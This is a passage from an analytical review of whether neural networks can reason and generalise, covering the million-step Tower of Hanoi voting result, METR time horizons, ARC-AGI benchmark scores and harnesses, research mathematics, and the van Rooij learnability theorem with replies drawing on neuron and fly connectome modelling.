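1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

At p = 0.999 and k = 2, the vote picks the wrong move about once in a million moves. This raises the chance of a perfect ten-disk solution from 36% to 99.9% and takes roughly twice the work.

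Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this method on a 20-disk tower, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't write out long reasoning, and required a lead of three votes. For each move, they gave a fresh copy of the model the current position, the previous move and a strategy for choosing the next one. They discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because those were more often wrong. The system made every move correctly. At p = 0.999, the chance of doing this without voting would be less than 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵.

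Voting works only if the right answer is the most likely one and the copies don't all make the same mistake. In this experiment a few positions caused many more errors than average, and one needed 18 rounds of votes. Voting also has to happen often. If each copy had to produce a long run of moves, two copies would rarely agree on the whole run, and the computation needed would grow exponentially with the run's length.

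The million moves therefore refute the claim that small errors must eventually ruin any long task a language model carries out. They don't show that a model could have planned the work, because the researchers chose the strategy and divided the task into single moves, and an ordinary program passed the position from one copy of the model to the next. Meyerson and colleagues also tried having models divide up multiplication problems themselves, and they describe the early results as promising. Many real tasks are harder to divide into steps, and for some it is hard to tell whether a step was right.

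### Longer tasks outside the puzzle

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures performance on longer and more realistic tasks, mainly in software. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which failed with eight disks, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

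Sinha and colleagues cite METR's earlier finding that the horizon doubled about every seven months. According to the January figures, it has doubled every 89 days since 2024. METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A March 2026 correction to its method, described in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

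These figures are better evidence than the Tower of Hanoi about whether models can do long, useful work, because software tasks involve planning and let a model test its work and fix mistakes. They are weaker evidence about whether models have the reliability Marcus wants. If LeCun's two assumptions held for these tasks, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would reach 95% reliability only on tasks that take a person up to about 70 minutes.

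## New kinds of puzzle: the ARC benchmarks

The models in Chan's tests did better on the river crossing when he used the puzzle's familiar names, so they were probably relying partly on memory. Memory helps less with a puzzle that nobody has published. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made a benchmark of such puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), and presented it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). It is now called ARC-AGI-1, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. ARC Prize, a foundation Chollet co-founded, runs it and its two successors.

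### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet argued that AI researchers were measuring the wrong thing. A high score at chess or Go shows skill, and developers can buy skill by building in knowledge or adding training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without its weights and averages, his formula for one task is

intelligence ∝ GD / (P + E).

GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the task's solution that the training doesn't reveal. P, the priors, is how much of the solution the system had before it started learning. E, the experience, is the relevant information it took in while learning. If two systems become equally good at a game of the same generalisation difficulty, but one needed only a tenth of the priors and experience, that one counts as ten times as intelligent on that game.

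Chollet defines these quantities by the length of the shortest programs that could perform the task. No general procedure can calculate such lengths, so nobody can compute a machine's intelligence from the formula. ARC is his practical substitute. It limits E by giving only a few examples of each puzzle. The puzzles rely only on basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, which is meant to keep P similar for people and machines.

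*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything we call intelligence reduces to this kind of efficiency, but accepts that efficiency is one sign of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a test made from one class of abstract puzzles may measure only aptitude for those puzzles.

In 2019 Chollet thought no existing machine-learning technique, including deep learning, looked able to solve ARC. He expected more from program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that turns each example input into its output. When he and Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize contest in 2024, they argued that scaling up language models would not lead to general intelligence. This claim describes a barrier for bigger networks trained on more data, but it doesn't rule out networks as one part of a system that also searches for programs.

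### One task and one game

An ARC task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. According to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), the grids are at most 30 by 30 cells, each cell has one of ten colours, and a task usually has two to six demonstration pairs. Here is one demonstration from a public ARC-AGI-1 task, with # for a coloured cell and a dot for a black one.

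```
Input      Output

#.#        #.#...#.#
...        .........
.#.        .#.....#.
           .........
           .........
           .........
           ...#.#...
           .........
           ....#....
```

The test input is

```
#.#
#.#
##.
```

The output is nine cells by nine, so it has room for nine copies of the input. The rule is to put a copy wherever the input has a coloured cell. The answer to the test therefore has six copies, two in each row of blocks, with gaps in the middle of the first two rows and at the right of the third.

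ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced these grids with small video games that come without instructions. One of the public games, ls20, is a maze seen from above. Four keys move a block through it, and a bar shrinks with every move. A panel in the corner shows a pattern, and a door in the maze shows a similar one. When the block crosses a certain symbol, the panel's pattern turns. The player has to discover that the goal is to turn the pattern until it matches the door's, then reach the door before the bar runs out. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) says that the games in an early preview had eight to ten levels each, and every level added something new to learn.

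Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on how many moves a player needs, which *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) calls action efficiency. The paper counts the benchmark as beaten when an AI matches human action efficiency on average across all the private games, none of which it has seen before.

### From 3% to nearly 100%

ARC-AGI-1 remained unsolved for about five years. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on it, using a very large amount of computation. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules. ARC Prize kept only tasks that at least two people had solved within two attempts, and its human testers averaged about 60%.

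| Date | System | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% |
| 2025 contest | Best entry | ARC-AGI-2, private set | 24% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-2 | 92.5% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC-AGI-3, official harness | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3, official harness | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 62.7% |
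| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

A harness is the software around a model in a test, which manages its memory, tools and number of attempts.

ARC Prize's *Results* lists later scores on ARC-AGI-3. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72%. The table gives one figure per model and doesn't separate the harnesses, so these scores may not be comparable with Astra's 62.7%.

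According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public played the ARC-AGI-3 games, and people can solve all of them. But the human baseline for each level is the median number of moves among players who completed it, so it excludes those who gave up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. A human entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* scored 95.3% on them. A model that scores 60% may therefore do better than a typical person but much worse than a good player.

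### Methods behind the gains

In June 2025 ARC Prize reported that reasoning models from every major laboratory had failed on ARC-AGI-2. It took this as strong evidence that the models had the same limitations, and concluded, "we still need new ideas for AGI!" A year later models of the same general kind passed 90%. Companies publish little about how they train these models, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from longer chains of thought rather than other changes. Smaller and more open projects show more clearly what can work.

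Chollet favoured program search. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each ARC-AGI-1 task. He ran them on the demonstrations, kept the ones that gave the right outputs, and used those to answer the test. This solved about 50% of the public evaluation tasks. In the 2026 contest on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize gave its first milestone prize to Tufa Labs for a small language model that plays each game by writing and running Python.

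Training at test time changes the network's weights for each puzzle. If a task has three demonstrations, the program hides the answer to each in turn and trains the network to produce it from the other two. Rotating, reflecting and recolouring the grids turns three demonstrations into hundreds of exercises. The network then answers the real test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) includes this method among the leading approaches in the contest that produced the 24% score.

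The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau at Samsung, has only about seven million weights. It drafts an answer, then repeatedly applies the same two-layer network to improve the draft. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

Some critics say that these methods succeed because they depart from plain neural networks. Chollet suggested in December 2024 that o3 was searching through possible chains of thought, much as a program-synthesis system searches through programs. Marcus argued in 2025 that models with code interpreters are the kind of hybrid of networks and symbols he had long recommended. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) goes further, treating the fixes that developers add to make networks systematic as patches on an architecture that still doesn't require systematicity. It argues that this analysis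 predicts the networks' persistent trouble with ARC.

Marcus's description fits Greenblatt's system, because an ordinary Python interpreter did the checking. It fits the others less well. Test-time training is gradient descent, the Tiny Recursive Model is a neural network run in a loop, and a chain of thought comes from the same transformer that gives the answer. According to ARC Prize's description, the two harnesses used for Astra's main results gave it no code interpreter. The results are still consistent with a narrower claim, that a language model with fixed weights cannot solve such puzzles without working through them first. The argument from persistent trouble with ARC has held up less well, because the trouble on ARC-AGI-2 had largely gone within months of its publication.

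### Two harnesses, two scores

The official ARC-AGI-3 harness originally gave every model the same simple interface. In July 2026 OpenAI objected that this interface was making its models forget. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI's own harness kept the reasoning and had the model summarise the record when it grew too long, which OpenAI calls compaction. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

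ARC Prize now reports both kinds of test. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. The difference for GPT-6 Astra was large at every level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
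| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The adapter was cheaper too. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, while the 62.7% run cost $26,098.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large gain in about two months. TNW's headline is overstated, because the harness doesn't contain the rules of any game. GPT-5.6 Sol also kept its reasoning in OpenAI's test and scored only 38.3%, though on the public games.

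Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers attribute Astra's record scores to "heavy prompt optimization", and that rival developers cannot use the adapter. Nothing in ARC Prize's account of the adapter suggests that anyone wrote prompts for these games. OpenAI says it uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product.

The Standard harness is fairer for ranking models from different companies, because each gets the same interface. But the adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, since a human player doesn't forget her plan after every move. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions.

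### Adaptation or preparation?

High scores could mean that models have become good at learning unfamiliar things, or that developers have prepared them for this kind of test. Preparation can mean memorising particular puzzles or training on thousands of similar ones. Chollet's definition counts all earlier training as priors or experience. Action efficiency counts only the moves made within the new game, so a model can score very well however much preparation it has had.

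Preparation clearly helps. According to ARC Prize, OpenAI said that it included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset in the o3 preview's training. Cognizant trained a transformer with 75 million weights only on ARC data, and it solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1. With such narrow training it can hardly be a general reasoner, and it scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. The software company Agno reports that a small Gemini model scored 37.33 on the public ARC-AGI-3 games on its own, and 96.42 with notes that another model had written about the same games. Agno sells such systems and ran the test itself, but the result is plausible because much of the work in these games is discovering the rules.

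A harness can also prepare a model too narrowly. Researchers at Duke University designed one around a few public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game.

Success on one version of ARC also doesn't carry over reliably to the next. In the November results, Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 57.5% and 0.42%. These models can work out the rule behind an unfamiliar grid but hardly ever master an unfamiliar game. Perhaps games need separate abilities, such as exploring and keeping track of a long history, or perhaps developers trained the models on many puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-2. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that systems still don't generalise robustly across the versions.

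The best evidence for adaptation is how Astra played games that ARC Prize had not published. With the adapter, it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. A program that tries moves at random or searches through all of them would need many more moves. ARC Prize found that once a leading model works out how a game operates, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected that models might solve the games but would need more exploration than people.

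Astra's notes support this reading. It invented a shorthand for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a planned sequence of changes. In a separate test with a code interpreter, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze game, then wrote others when it met fights and moving patrols. Memorised solutions would not have produced tools that fit rules it had only just discovered. But the notes don't show how many similar games it had practised on in training.

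People come to the test prepared too, and many of ARC Prize's testers had presumably played video games for years, so preparation alone doesn't make a model's success illegitimate. The important question is how far from its training a model can still succeed. A model that could adapt to anything a person can would have done well from the first day, but leading models scored under 1% when ARC-AGI-3 appeared and got close to 100% only within the next eight months. OpenAI showed that the original harness explains some of the poor start, but GPT-5.6 Sol still scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average person after the harness was fixed.

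ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Its next benchmark may test open-ended innovation. The first scores, from before developers can practise on the format, will be more informative than those from a year later. The current ARC results refute the claim that networks cannot learn the rules of an unfamiliar puzzle from a few examples or moves. They can't show whether networks learn as efficiently as people in Chollet's full sense, because that depends on how much data the networks used in earlier training.

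### Research mathematics

Mathematical research offers another test of novelty. For FrontierMath Tier 4, the research institute Epoch AI asked mathematicians to write problems at the level of a small research project, with answers that a computer can check, and kept nearly all of them private. According to QbitAI, the best score was about 5% when Epoch launched the set of 50 problems in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the benchmark saturated.

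Astra may have been prepared for this test too, since OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems and solutions, though Epoch held some back. But its score is so high that it must have solved nearly all of the problems, including any in the corrected set that OpenAI had never seen. A more serious limitation is that the test checks only the final answer, which a model can sometimes guess from a pattern without being able to prove it.

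Open problems avoid both difficulties, because there is no known answer to leak and mathematicians can check the whole proof. But a problem listed as open sometimes already has a published solution. Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than a thousand problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with the status of each. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Bloom replied that the model had found solutions in existing papers he didn't know about, which is useful but is not new mathematics.

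A stronger case came in January 2026, when GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system that writes computer-checkable proofs, solved Erdős problem 728. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had done this more or less on its own. Nobody found an earlier solution, though similar results by similar methods existed. OpenAI has since claimed a much bigger result for GPT-5.6 Sol, a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, open since the 1970s. The conjecture is that in any network of points and lines that stays connected when any one line is removed, some collection of loops uses every line exactly twice.

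A correct proof of such a conjecture is hard to explain as the result of preparation for a test. The proof may well recombine known techniques, but so do most human proofs, and both critics and defenders of Fodor and Pylyshyn would count making new combinations as the ability in dispute. These successes are weaker evidence about reliability, because companies announce the problems their models solve but seldom publish how many they tried. Without that number, readers can't calculate a failure rate as they can with a benchmark.

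## A proof that human-like AI cannot be learned, and the reply that brains exist

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that no method can learn human-like behaviour from data in a realistic time. They accept that human thought may be a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person could exist. The learnability barrier they describe would apply to every method of machine learning, including those nobody has invented yet. This makes their claim much more general than benchmark scores and solved conjectures, which are evidence about particular models.

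The theorem fails, but for a different reason than the common reply gives. That reply, that human brains exist and so something must have found them, largely does not address the theorem.

### Dr. Ingenia's problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build an AI that behaves like a person. Ingenia can collect examples of what people do, each consisting of a situation s, written as n bits, and a behaviour b. The examples come from a distribution D. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of those that a person might show in situation s. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

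Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program has to beat it. Ingenia's method need only produce such a program with probability δ(n). Both ε and δ can be very small, as long as they don't shrink faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. Suppose one of four possible behaviours is appropriate, and both ε and δ are 1/n. For situations of 100 bits (n = 100), the program has to be right 26% of the time instead of 25%, and the method can fail to produce such a program in 99 out of 100 attempts.

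Ingenia also has data without errors or bias, a free choice of learning method, and a guarantee that a suitable program exists. Real engineers don't have perfect data, so van Rooij and colleagues argue that the real problem must be at least as hard as Ingenia's.

### The proof

The proof relies on an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples that each pair an input x of n bits with an answer y of one bit, and promises that one of two things is true:

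- some efficient program of size at most k always gives the right answer
- no program of that size is right with a probability above ½ + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1

The task is to find out which case is true. If n is 10,000 and c is ½, the advantage over guessing in the second case is at most 1/2¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero. The two cases can still be very hard to tell apart, because the answers of a regular program can look like noise to anyone who doesn't know the program. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard, so an efficient way to solve it would give an efficient way to solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. These include many scheduling and routing problems for which decades of work have produced no efficient method.

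Now suppose that Ingenia has an efficient learning method M. Van Rooij and colleagues use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, and set K equal to k.
2. Run M many times, so that it produces many candidate programs.
3. Test the candidates on fresh examples and keep the best one.
4. If it clearly beats guessing, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

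If a perfect program exists, M has some chance of finding a program that beats guessing, and running M many times makes success likely. If each run has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 500 runs all fail is less than 1%. If no program beats guessing, M cannot find one. An efficient M would therefore solve an NP-hard problem efficiently. Nearly all complexity theorists believe this is impossible, although no one has proved it. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that M doesn't exist, and call this result the Ingenia theorem.

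### Their conclusions about AI

They infer from the theorem that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, and they extend this conclusion to broad abilities such as language and reasoning. They call current systems decoys, and argue that anyone who finds one very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. They also argue that building a mind in pieces wouldn't help, because an efficient way to learn the pieces and join them would be an efficient way to learn the whole.

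Their main concern is cognitive science. They want researchers to stop treating engineered systems as theories of the mind and to use computation to check theories instead, for example by asking whether a proposed account of planning would need more computation than any brain could perform. That advice doesn't depend on the theorem. But the public version of the argument was mostly about AI. The Dutch trade magazine Computable reported that there would never be enough computing power to reach human-level cognition through machine learning, and quoted van Rooij calling it "impossible". *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 journal article, applies the same warning to psychology.

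Even if the proof were sound, the claim about the next few decades would not follow from it. The proof is asymptotic, like most of the theorems about fixed-depth transformers, and gives no size at which the problem becomes infeasible.

The low standard for success is also a problem for their interpretation of current systems. A language model that chose at random among 50,000 tokens would match the next token of a human text about once in 50,000 tries, and real models match it far more often. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that AI systems are wrong in exponentially many situations. But their formula weights situations by how often they occur in D. There are about 10³⁰¹ strings of 1,000 bits, and hardly any describe a situation that a person could meet, so a program could be wrong on nearly all of them and still meet the standard.

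### Guerzhoy's objection

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) finds the error where the proof treats x and y as situations and behaviours. Van Rooij and colleagues describe D in Ingenia's problem as the distribution of what people actually do, but in the proof D can be any distribution that an efficient program can sample from. A method that learns human behaviour might fail on Hirahara's artificial examples, in which case nobody could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

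If D can be anything, the proof works, but it shows only that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy illustrates the error with ImageNet. If "the labels on ImageNet photographs" replaces "what people do", every step of the proof stays the same, so learning to label those photographs should be intractable too. But neural networks have labelled them well since 2012. The argument would also rule out learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is trivial.

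He compares the mistake to one about logical formulas. Deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a formula true is NP-complete in general, but an efficient method exists for formulas whose clauses each have at most two terms. Showing that a particular formula is hard therefore requires examining that formula. In the same way, no one can show that human behaviour is hard to learn without examining it.

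Human behaviour has a lot of structure. Chess players make legal moves, and the photographs people look at have regular patterns of edges and shapes. A learning method succeeds when its inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others, suits the structure of the data. The shared weights of convolutional networks, for example, suit images. The "no free lunch" theorems imply that no learning method is best for every conceivable problem, but learning human behaviour does not require one that is.

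The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety, makes a similar point about brains in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had cited a no free lunch theorem to argue that general intelligence does not exist. MIRI replies that human brains work in many environments that evolution never prepared them for, including the Moon, because past experience is still a guide to the future there. Brains would fail in a universe where past experience was no guide, but AI doesn't have to work in that universe either.

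### Can the proof be repaired?

According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has implied that restricting D to distributions an efficient program can sample from is important. But the restriction excludes very little. It allows the output of a program that prints gibberish, or of one that prints the values of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

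A better defence of the proof appeals to the generality of human thought. Van Rooij and colleagues note that a person with pen and paper can in principle compute anything a computer can, so human behaviour might include the outputs of functions that are infeasible to learn. Guerzhoy anticipates this defence. If the data include what the person wrote on the paper, the function may become much easier to learn, as parity does with labels for the intermediate steps. Without those written steps, the problem is no longer a natural one. For example, neither a person nor a machine can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key that is used only once, so an AI could fail at this and still be just like a person.

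Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the theorem as van Rooij and colleagues present it. He does not claim that human behaviour is feasible to learn, and nobody has proved that it is. A repaired proof would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that no inductive bias suits it. Guerzhoy regards both as serious obstacles.

### Three premises of the existence argument

The existence argument adds little to Guerzhoy's reply, because Ingenia's problem already assumes that a human-like program exists. The argument is more useful against representation barriers. How much it proves depends on how many of these premises are true:

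- Brains are networks of neurons, and some brains do the task.
- Artificial units can do whatever the neurons contribute to the task.
- A feasible search can find the right network.

The first premise is enough to refute the claim that no network of neurons can do the task. That premise isn't controversial for most tasks, although people normally need pen and paper for some, such as multiplying sixty-digit numbers. A conclusion about artificial networks also needs the second premise, and a conclusion about what developers could achieve needs all three.

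### How many units make a neuron?

A pyramidal neuron, the main type of cell in the cerebral cortex, is much more complicated than an artificial unit. It receives thousands of inputs along branching fibres called dendrites. The effect of an input depends on where and when it arrives, and on nearby activity on the same branch.

David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured the difference in 2021. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer simulation of a rat pyramidal neuron, then trained artificial networks to predict its output to the millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers to match it well. When the researchers removed NMDA receptors from the simulated neuron, one hidden layer was enough. Much of the complexity therefore came from these receptors, which let neighbouring inputs strengthen one another.

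Human neurons seem to be even harder for artificial networks to predict. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compares simulated human and rat neurons from the same layers of the cortex. Artificial networks with 128 units per layer predicted the human neurons less accurately than the rat neurons at every network depth. The proposed explanation is that human neurons have larger, more complex dendrites and NMDA receptors that respond more steeply.

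A real neuron can also learn to classify patterns, as the simple unit does. In *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, Moldwin and Segev (2020) applied the perceptron's learning rule to a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron. The task was to sort up to 2,000 patterns into two classes. The simulated neuron did about as well as an ordinary perceptron, although inputs on its most distant branches were less effective.

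In Beniaguev and colleagues' study, an artificial network learned to imitate the neuron. This supports the second premise more than it undermines it, although people sometimes cite the result as evidence that artificial networks are too simple to match brains. The best network used 896 units, in seven layers of 128, to imitate one neuron. At that rate, the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would need about 8 × 10¹³ units. That number is enormous, but it grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

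The evidence has gaps, however. The artificial networks imitated a simulated neuron, not a living one, and the simulated neuron's connections did not change as they would during learning. Small errors in imitating each neuron could also build up when billions of imitation neurons send signals to one another.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reject the second premise. They argue that brains are complex systems whose behaviour no mathematical model can capture, and that general AI is therefore mathematically impossible. In their view, universal approximation theorems don't show otherwise, and neither does the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which holds roughly that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical process. They also stress that human environments are non-ergodic, meaning that even a long record of the past doesn't reveal everything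 that can happen.

Landgrebe and Smith are right that universal approximation theorems aren't enough, because someone still has to show that a brain's contribution to a task is a function of the kind those theorems cover. But an artificial network does not have to predict what a brain will do. A weather model can produce storms that behave like real ones even though it can't predict which storms will occur next month. Human brains also cope with non-ergodic environments, so Landgrebe and Smith need to explain why computers could not.

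### The fruit fly as a test

A small, completely mapped brain is the best place to test whether wiring and simple units are enough to reproduce what a brain does. In October 2024, Sven Dorkenwald and a large consortium published a wiring map, or connectome, of the whole brain of an adult female fruit fly. The map contains 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, the junctions through which neurons send signals. *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* describes an earlier simulation with 20,089 neurons and about a million synapses. That simulation used connections estimated from images of individual neurons and covered only the resting brain.

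Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the new map into a simulation with very simple neurons. Each neuron has a voltage v that follows

τ·dv/dt = −(v − v₀) + g,

where v₀ is the resting voltage, τ sets how quickly v returns to it, and g is the recent input from other neurons. When v reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and v is reset. The effect of one neuron on another depends on the number of synapses between them, and its sign depends on which chemical the sending neuron probably releases. All neurons follow the same equation with the same constants, and nobody trained the network to do anything.

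When Shiu and colleagues activated the neurons that taste sugar, the simulation correctly predicted which other neurons respond to the taste and which ones the fly needs to start feeding. It also predicted which neurons would trigger the motor neurons for feeding, and the team tested those predictions in living flies by switching neurons on with light. The simulation also accurately predicted how different tastes interact, and it identified a small circuit that flies use to groom their antennae.

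The simulated neurons are silent until something stimulates them, whereas many real neurons fire all the time. The simulation also leaves out the shape of each neuron, direct electrical connections and most of the slower chemical signals that change how a circuit works, so it can't explain why a hungry fly responds to sugar differently from a full one. Its connections don't change, so it can't learn.

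In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a network from the measured connections among 64 types of cell in the fly's motion-detecting pathways. These measurements don't show how quickly each type responds or how strong its synapses are, so the team left these properties as 734 adjustable numbers and set them by using gradient descent to train the network to detect motion in videos. They never trained it on recordings from real neurons, but its predictions of their activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

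The method needs a good guess about what the circuit is for, and the study covered only motion vision. Networks trained from different starting values could detect motion about equally well even though some types of cell behaved differently from one network to another, so a wiring map and a task are not always enough to determine how the circuit works.

Other research shows that the wiring map alone does not settle how the fly's brain works. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, used only the connections to predict that six types of cell help the fly recognise shapes, which still needed testing in real neurons. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* compares two ways of analysing the wiring. In the first, short paths join almost any two neurons, which suggests that signals can spread through the whole brain. In the second, a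 model of the activity suggests that the brain consists largely of small, independent circuits. Deciding between these accounts will take experiments that stimulate neurons and measure the effects elsewhere.

Claims that someone has emulated a whole fly go well beyond these results. In 2025, Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues published in *Nature* a detailed simulation of a fly's body that walks and flies realistically. Its legs and wings are controlled by artificial networks trained with reinforcement learning, not by copies of the fly's own circuits. The 2024 brain map doesn't contain all of those circuits, because it leaves out the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. Someone could connect Shiu and colleagues' brain model to such a body and get a convincing video. The brain model might then determine when the simulated fly feeds, but the lifelike walking would be evidence only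 about the training.

The fly results support the second premise for a few reactions and for motion vision, where units much simpler than real neurons reproduced much of what the circuits do. Nobody has shown the same for how a fly learns, courts a mate or finds its way, let alone for human reasoning.

### What evolution's search proves

*10 quick takes about AGI* argues that the human brain puts an upper limit on how hard it is to find algorithms for abstract reasoning, because evolution, an undirected process, produced them through repeated mutation. They run in a brain of about 1,000 cubic centimetres that uses 10 watts.

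That limit may be far too high to be useful. In a 2020 report on AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra estimated that the nervous systems of all generations of our ancestors performed about 10⁴¹ operations in total. A million chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, would need about three trillion years to match that. Engineers can probably search much more efficiently, since gradient descent calculates a useful direction for every weight while mutation changes genes blindly, but evolution's success doesn't prove that they can.

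Another problem is that evolution may have been lucky. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that anyone who asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve must live on a planet where it did. We would observe this one success even if evolution failed on nearly every planet with life, so we can infer little from it about how hard the search was. They also noted that some abilities evolved independently in several lineages, which is better evidence that those abilities are not extremely hard to evolve.

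Van Rooij's research group has responded to arguments from evolution. In *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019) examine the theory that people get by with a set of quick rules of thumb suited to their environment. Following such rules is easy, but the group argues that finding a well-suited set is intractable. In a 2020 follow-up, they conclude that appeals to evolution only move the difficulty from the thinker to the process that produced the thinker. It is fair to ask how evolution overcame that difficulty. But the argument would have the same weakness as the Ingenia theorem if it were used to prove that evolution could not have succeeded, because a problem that is intractable across all possible environments can be manageable in the actual one.

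Evolution also had a different task from Ingenia's. Any animal that survived and reproduced counted as a success, whereas Ingenia has to imitate existing behaviour using examples alone. Imitating something can be much harder than inventing it. For example, anyone can make up a secret key and encrypt messages with it, but recovering the key from the messages may be infeasible. So the Ingenia theorem could have been true even though brains evolved. By the same reasoning, a sound version of the theorem would not rule out building a capable AI another way, such as by rewarding success.

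### Which barrier claims it refutes

| Barrier claim | Effect of an animal that does the task |
|---|---|
| No network of neurons can do it | Refuted |
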